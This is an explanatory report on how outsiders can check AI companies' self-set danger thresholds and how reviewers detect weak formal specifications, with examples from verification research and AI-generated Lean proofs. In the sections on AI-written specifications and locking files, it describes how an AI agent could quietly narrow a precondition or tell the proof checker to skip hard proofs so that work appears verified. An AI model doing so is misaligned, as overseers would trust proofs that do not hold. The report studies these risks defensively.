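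Both authors have a financial interest in this argument. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would keep out some of its competitors. But their warning fits the history of the Common Criteria, in which vendors paid the laboratories that examined their products and strict laboratories complained of losing business. The omissions are also easy to verify because the text is two pages long.

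The three sets of rules divide the work as follows:

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the dangers | The law defines catastrophic risk | The code names four, and companies look for others | The accord gives examples |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company, which must justify them | The company |
| Who checks | The company, which must disclose its use of outsiders | Usually independent evaluators as well as the company; the AI Office can examine the result | An auditor hired by the company |
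| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Only the EU's arrangement gives an outside authority both the company's reasons and the power to punish the company if those reasons are inadequate. Even there, the company writes the first draft of its own thresholds, and the authority has to know enough to object. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. A government body that chose its own tests, as AISI did with Zero Energy, would take away much of the discretion described above, but it would still need the company to grant access unless the law required it.

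### Evidence that would show leniency

The cases so far are mixed. Anthropic loosened a standard shortly before having to meet it, while OpenAI gave its own model the highest danger rating and accepted a delay. A few examples, chosen because they attracted attention, cannot show whether self-set thresholds are usually too lenient, but the companies could publish evidence that would.

The easiest evidence to produce is a dated history of every threshold, test and pass mark, with the dates of the results and releases they affected. If companies tightened their rules about as often as they loosened them, with no pattern in the timing, that would suggest they were revising the rules as they learned more. Loosening that clustered in the weeks before a launch would suggest they were changing the rules to make the launch easier. Outsiders can already compile part of this history from published frameworks,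 but not the internal pass marks.

Companies could also state before testing which scores would change their decision, and report every run afterwards. If publishing the statement would help people build weapons, they could file it with a regulator instead. This would answer Stein-Perlman's complaint and make it much harder to pick the best of 20 tests.

Outside ratings would be even more informative if the outsiders made them before seeing the company's. Honest disagreements should go in either direction about equally often. If a company and an outside body disagreed about ten models, the company would give the lower danger rating in at least nine of them only about 1 percent of the time by chance. Zero Energy provides one comparison, in which the two sides agreed.

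To check a company's elicitation, evaluators could take each model it had rated below a threshold and spend another six months trying to draw out the ability in question, using only the tools that existed at the time of the rating. If they often succeeded, the company's original tests were too weak.

None of this would show why a company had been lenient. To tell a mistake from deception, an investigator would need to know what staff believed when they approved a threshold, and whether anyone had warned them that it was too weak. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, so some of those warnings may reach the authorities.

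## Can a reviewer tell that a specification is weak?

Publishing a threshold or a theorem helps outsiders only if someone reading it can tell when it is too weak. All four views about who should write specifications depend on whether reviewers can do this. A regulator who challenges a developer's safety case has to recognise a weak claim, an outside body has to find the gaps in its own draft, and attackers need a definition of success that covers the harm. The sceptics expect reviewers to keep missing something important. Reviewers have several techniques for finding weaknesses and can partly automate some of them.

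### Vacuity detection

A vacuity check looks for parts of a specification that made no difference to the result. For example, suppose a specification requires that every request is eventually answered. The reviewer replaces "eventually answered" with "false" and runs the checker again. Because "false" can never hold, the system can now pass only if no request ever occurs. If it still passes, its original pass was vacuous.

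The reviewer can then replace "request" with "true". The system must now always send another answer eventually, whether or not anybody asked. A system might pass this version because a timer triggers its answers. In general, the tool replaces each part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the requirement harder to meet.

Beer and colleagues, who verified hardware designs at IBM, gave the first formal treatment of vacuity in 1997. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes the IBM group's experience that about 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new design, and that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed surroundings. The figure comes from engineers' early drafts, so it does not show how often published safety claims are vacuous. Kupferman and Vardi later extended the check to more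 expressive specifications and examined each formula more closely. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* points out that they did not address how practical or useful the closer check was, so their work offers no industrial rate to compare with IBM's.

Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, programs that explore every state a system can reach. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that usually decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. Tests can also pass vacuously. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests of the rule that a machine stops whenever somebody presses the emergency button, and nobody presses the button in any of them. All 1,000 tests pass. Ball and Kupferman's method would find that the requirement to stop had no effect on the results, and the company would need more tests.

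People can miss vacuity when they read a specification. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, mentions a formally verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) from Notional Finance. In January 2022, the company found that the contract allowed double spending. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had not caught it.

A dishonest developer could defeat the basic check by letting a single request occur and answering it. The check also can't find a requirement that nobody wrote. Ball and Kupferman note that the designer often writes the specification, so behaviour missing from it has probably escaped the designer's attention too.

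### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, the reviewer plants a small fault in a program that meets the specification, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs the verifier again to see whether it rejects the changed program. If the verifier rejects 35 of 50 such programs, the specification scores 70 percent. The 15 that pass are more useful than the score, because each may be an example of bad behaviour that the specification allows.

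Some survivors are harmless because the change had no effect on what the program does. If that is true of five of the 15, the specification caught 35 faults out of 45, or 78 percent. The score also depends on who picks the faults, because a developer could plant only obvious ones. Small random changes also rarely resemble a backdoor designed to meet the specification.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) look for evidence of a weak specification that anyone can recheck. They use *MutDafny* (2025), a tool that plants faults in programs written in Dafny. When an altered program still passes, they run it alongside the original and look for an input on which the two give different answers. One program they examined calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. If the only rung is 463 units up and the longest allowed step is 1, the program correctly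 returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also passed, because the specification required only that the answer not be negative.

For other specifications, Silva and colleagues show that each input has only one permitted answer by having Dafny prove that any two answers meeting the specification for the same input must be equal. Between the two methods, their tool automatically classified 91 percent of 3,910 specifications.

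A specification can permit only one answer and still be wrong. One that required the ladder program always to return 0 would pass this test. An author may also leave some freedom on purpose, as in Jaeger and Hardin's list of accounts, which could be in any order. The tool finds the freedom, but the reviewer still has to decide whether somebody could misuse that freedom.

Goldweber and colleagues' tool leaves the program unchanged, makes the specification slightly stricter, and checks whether the existing proof still works. If so, the program does more than its original specification requires. The reviewer then examines the behaviour that the original specification allows but the stricter one forbids.

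Researchers tested 14 specifications in 2024, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten mistakes across all six systems. The systems' developers confirmed all ten. In Amazon's encryption library, for example, a program that turned every message into a single zero byte would have met the specification. The library appeared to work correctly, but a later update could have broken it without invalidating the proof.

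The team used two methods besides stricter specifications. They searched automatically for outputs that the specification did not constrain, which gave the first hint of five mistakes. They found three more by writing small proofs about particular cases, such as a proof that the specification allows a certain output for a certain input.

The method takes a lot of computing but leaves a manageable number of results for a person to review. For a protocol used by groups of computers on Ethereum, the tool tried 110 stricter versions of the attacker model in about three hours on 21 servers, and kept seven for review. One was a false alarm. Three suggested that the model restricted the attacker too much, and the other three led the researchers to a possible safety violation. The results show that experts can make such mistakes, but not how often they occur in verified software generally, because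 the researchers were testing their own tool on systems they had chosen.

### Contests scored on planted faults

Certora, a company that makes verification tools for smart contracts, uses planted faults to score specifications written by outsiders. In August 2023, it ran a contest with Code4rena, an organisation of security researchers, in which 39 people wrote specifications for the cryptocurrency exchange GMX. According to Code4rena's *Certora-GMX Formal Verification* (2023), contestants could practise on public faults, but the organisers released the private ones only at the end. Contestants therefore couldn't write a rule to fit each private fault. Code4rena's *Certora-GMX Formal Verification Findings & Analysis Report* (2024) lists 28 faults. One made the program store the number 1 whatever value it received, and another removed the check that allowed only an authorised controller to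 set prices.

Certora (2025) published fuller results for two later contests on the Stellar blockchain:

| Contest | Participants | Rules written | Rules that caught a planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 21 | 996 | 229 (23 percent) |
| Aquarius | 26 | 1,627 | 456 (28 percent) |

About three quarters of the rules caught none of the planted faults. They may still have been useful, because they could guard against other faults. But a developer who advertised "996 verified properties" would give customers little idea of how much those properties ruled out.

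The prizes encouraged contestants to look where others had not. A fault paid each contestant less when more people caught it, so a fault that only one person caught paid that person ten times what an equally weighted fault paid each of ten people. Finding a real vulnerability paid much more. These prizes give specification writers some of an attacker's motivation, though the organisers still choose most of the targets. Certora's *Gambit*, a tool that plants faults automatically, uses the share of faults a rule catches as a proxy for the rule's quality. A company that wanted a high score could therefore ask for a different set of faults.

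### Assumption audits

In an assumption audit, the reviewer lists every axiom and hypothesis behind a claim and asks who makes sure that each one is true. Suppose a proof shows that a lift never moves with its doors open, assuming that the door sensor works, that the motor obeys a stop command within a tenth of a second, and that nobody installs other software. The maintenance company tests the sensor and the manufacturer tested the motor. Nobody controls who installs software, so the audit finds a gap even though the proof contains no mistake.

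Lean automatically lists a proof's axioms and unfinished lemmas, which helps a reviewer find some weaknesses. The list omits conditions in the theorem itself, such as the contradictory one in SP1, so someone has to read those.

Reviewers can also test some assumptions. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built verified fixes for 500 real software faults. Each proof covers the new code and assumes certain facts about the older functions it calls. An automated tester runs each of these functions on random inputs and on cases an AI agent chose, and a single counterexample is enough to reject an assumption. This works for software that a reviewer can run, but a claim about how users or attackers will behave is much harder to test.

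Goldweber and colleagues found that an attacker model can contain mistakes that hide one another. They examined QBFT, a protocol that lets computers on a blockchain agree on the next block even if some of them are dishonest. In a real network, a dishonest computer can copy a signature from any message it receives and reuse it, but the model allowed this for only some kinds of message, which made the attacker too weak. Two other mistakes gave computers too much freedom, for example by letting an attacker send honest computers' signatures that it had never received.

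The safety proof succeeded with all three mistakes in the model. When the researchers let the attacker copy signatures freely, the proof failed, and they constructed a violation of the safety property. The violation depended on one of the other mistakes, so it does not show that QBFT was unsafe. But a reviewer who took the successful proof as evidence that the model was right would have missed all three mistakes.

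A reviewer who audits a written list of assumptions cannot examine one that nobody recorded, such as the 2005 Wi-Fi model's assumption that messages are not repeated.

### Independent restatement

In an independent restatement, a second person who has not seen the original specification writes one from the same informal description, and may notice something the first author forgot. A reviewer then tries to prove that each version implies the other. If either proof fails, the reviewer looks for behaviour that one version allows and the other forbids.

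Suppose the first author specifies sorting as "the result is in order" and the second adds "and contains the same numbers as the original list". The second version implies the first, but not the other way round. Given the list 1, 6, 7, 2, a program that returns an empty list meets only the first version. The reviewer can show the customer this example and ask whether it is acceptable. Even if the two versions agree, both may be wrong.

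The benefit depends on the two authors making different mistakes. If each independently forgets a requirement 20 percent of the time, both forget it only 4 percent of the time. But if the informal description leaves the requirement out, they may both forget it for that reason, and the comparison will then find nothing. A developer who wrote the description could therefore pass on its own omissions to an otherwise independent author.

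The second party could save time by writing only examples. In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes that a separate AI agent read the original request, write sample inputs with their correct outputs, and prove that the specification requires those outputs. Hickey does not report how many weak specifications this would catch. A few examples would probably expose the ladder specification, but not a backdoor that opens on one rare input.

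### Specifications written by AI

AI models increasingly write the specification as well as the program and the proof. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications that six models wrote for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. It checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct answers and rejected invalid inputs and wrong answers. Some tests came from competitors trying to break one another's programs, and those tests found failures that the official ones missed.

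In one example, a program must find the first position of 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from 0, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain 20 also accepts 3. Another version has a precondition that wrongly requires each number to be larger than the one before. That excludes this valid list, so a program that fails on repeated numbers could still pass verification.

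The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a faithful specification for 77.8 percent of the problems. Other frontier models did so for 51 to 58 percent, and open-weight models for 21 to 26 percent. They often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better. Another AI model, asked to review the specifications, missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught, so its review was not a reliable substitute for testing.

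Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in Claude Opus 4.8 when it worked on real faults in large programs. It fixed 85 percent of them unaided and 95 percent when the researchers supplied a correct specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided.

AI auditors then tried to find wrong programs that would satisfy the model's specifications and correct programs that would not. Ma and colleagues report that 56 percent of the specifications passed this audit. They also report failure rates of 51 percent where the model had fixed the fault and 92 percent where it had not, which would mean that fewer than half passed overall. The two sets of figures can't describe the same group of specifications, but both suggest that failure was common. The usual problem was that a specification constrained only part of the required behaviour.

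One of the study's checks would work for almost any repair. The reviewer runs the old, faulty program against the new specification. If the old program passes, the specification does not rule out the fault that prompted the repair.

These studies measure how often models fail, but not how often they weaken a specification on purpose. Hickey lists this as a high risk, because an agent could change a precondition to get a difficult proof through, but gives no rate. Narrowing the precondition to cover fewer inputs would make the proof easier. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small model trained to write verified programs, and found that weak or misdirected specifications far outnumbered trivial cheating. This suggests a lack of skill more than gaming, but a more capable model could narrow a precondition in a way that looks like an ordinary mistake.

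### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics is a useful test case because the intended theorem is often already in print. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The first announcements presented this as the solution to a problem open for nearly 30 years, but the Lean statement turned out to be an easier version.

The problem is to find which sets of numbers have powers that add up to every sufficiently large whole number. If the set is 3, 4 and 7, and 1 counts as a power of all three, the available powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on, each used at most once. The first five can make every total from 0 to 10. Adding 7 extends this to 17, and adding 9 extends it to 26. Each new power is at most one more than the sum of the earlier ones, so no gap appears. A similar argument works for any set where the fractions 1/(*d*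 − 1), one for each number *d* in the set, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

Erdős and three colleagues had posed the harder question in a 1996 paper, where the powers start at 3, 4 and 7 and there are no 1s to fill the gaps. Erdős's later wording was ambiguous, so the easier version was a fair reading, and the substitution need not have been deliberate. Lean could not detect the substitution because the theorem it checked was true.

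OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 raised the same question on a much larger scale. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The post recommends tests to run before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and says that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

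It also counted 290 theorems with Lean code, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture.

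OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena suspects that the company published the collection before some of the formalisations were complete. The omissions look like a matter of convenience, but readers who saw a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem. These 38 mismatches are also the easiest to find, because the main theorem is missing from the code. A reviewer would have to read the other statements closely to notice a problem like the extra 1s in the Erdős case.

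### Comparing statements and locking files

Comparator, the Lean tool described earlier, stops a prover from substituting an easier theorem only if the trusted party chooses the definitions as well as the statement. Suppose the statement is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If another file defined "prime" as any number greater than 0, the statement would look like a famous conjecture but would be trivial to prove.

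OpenAI prepared for this kind of comparison in an earlier release of ten results, which included a directory of challenges for rechecking the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, reports that the main files contained no unfinished lemmas and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Including challenges is good practice, but if one company writes both the proofs and the challenges, a match shows only that its own files agree, so somebody who knows the original problem still has to approve the challenge.

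Software developers can get similar protection by making specification files read-only while an AI agent writes the code and the proof, as Hickey recommends. Automatic checks would then reject unproved axioms, plant faults in the program, and require at least one input that meets the precondition. The last check rules out contradictory preconditions, but a precondition that covers only one input in a million would still pass.

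The lock also has to cover the definitions that the specification uses and the settings of the proof checker. Otherwise an agent could leave the specification alone and tell the checker to skip the difficult proofs, as libcrux's build process did by default. Developers still need a way to correct the specification, because a failed proof sometimes shows that the specification was wrong. A named person from outside the team that benefits from the proof could approve each change after seeing the old and new versions side by side.

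### How well people find weak specifications

Few experiments have tested how well people find planted faults in specifications. The closest evidence comes from Silva and colleagues, who rechecked 218 specifications that people had labelled as strong or weak. Twenty of the labels were wrong, and in 19 of those cases the annotators had called a weak specification strong, even though they had no product to sell.

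These figures do not show what share of weak specifications people miss, because that depends on how many of the 218 were weak. If 100 were weak, the annotators missed 19 percent of them. If only 30 were, they missed 63 percent. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, found a similar problem in human-written specifications. Automated testing flagged about 10 percent of the published specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

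Researchers have run planted-fault tests on AI reviewers. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) gives models a deliberately weakened specification and asks for a program that meets it but does the wrong thing. The prompt discloses that the specification has been weakened, so the test measures how well a model finds a gap when told there is one, whereas a real reviewer doesn't know whether a gap exists.

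Hickey has designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which software engineers and AI models would answer questions about five specifications, plus a control with one deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory. The main aim is to compare the readability of two formal languages, and one wrong clause would be too few to show which kinds of weakness people overlook.

A better experiment would mix sound specifications with faulty ones and not tell reviewers how many were faulty. The faults should include contradictions, narrowed preconditions, missing properties, missing attackers and restricted scope. Some should be real mistakes from past projects, and others should come from people paid for each fault the reviewers miss, because a method that catches honest mistakes may fail against someone who has studied it. Buyers' engineers, specialists and AI models should all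 review the specifications, with and without the tools described above.

The researchers should report the detection rate for each kind of fault, the time the review took and the number of false alarms. If ten of 100 specifications are weak, and a reviewer flags 80 percent of the weak ones and 20 percent of the sound ones, the reviewer will flag eight weak specifications and 18 sound ones. More than two thirds of the warnings will then be wrong, and a busy regulator might start to ignore them. To distinguish reliably between reviewers who catch 60 percent of faults and reviewers who catch 80 percent, the experiment would need about 80 independent judgements of faulty specifications from each group.

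Each reviewer should also have to describe a harmful system that the specification would accept. An example like the ladder program that always returns 0 is hard to dispute and gives the developer something to fix, which a vague suspicion does not.
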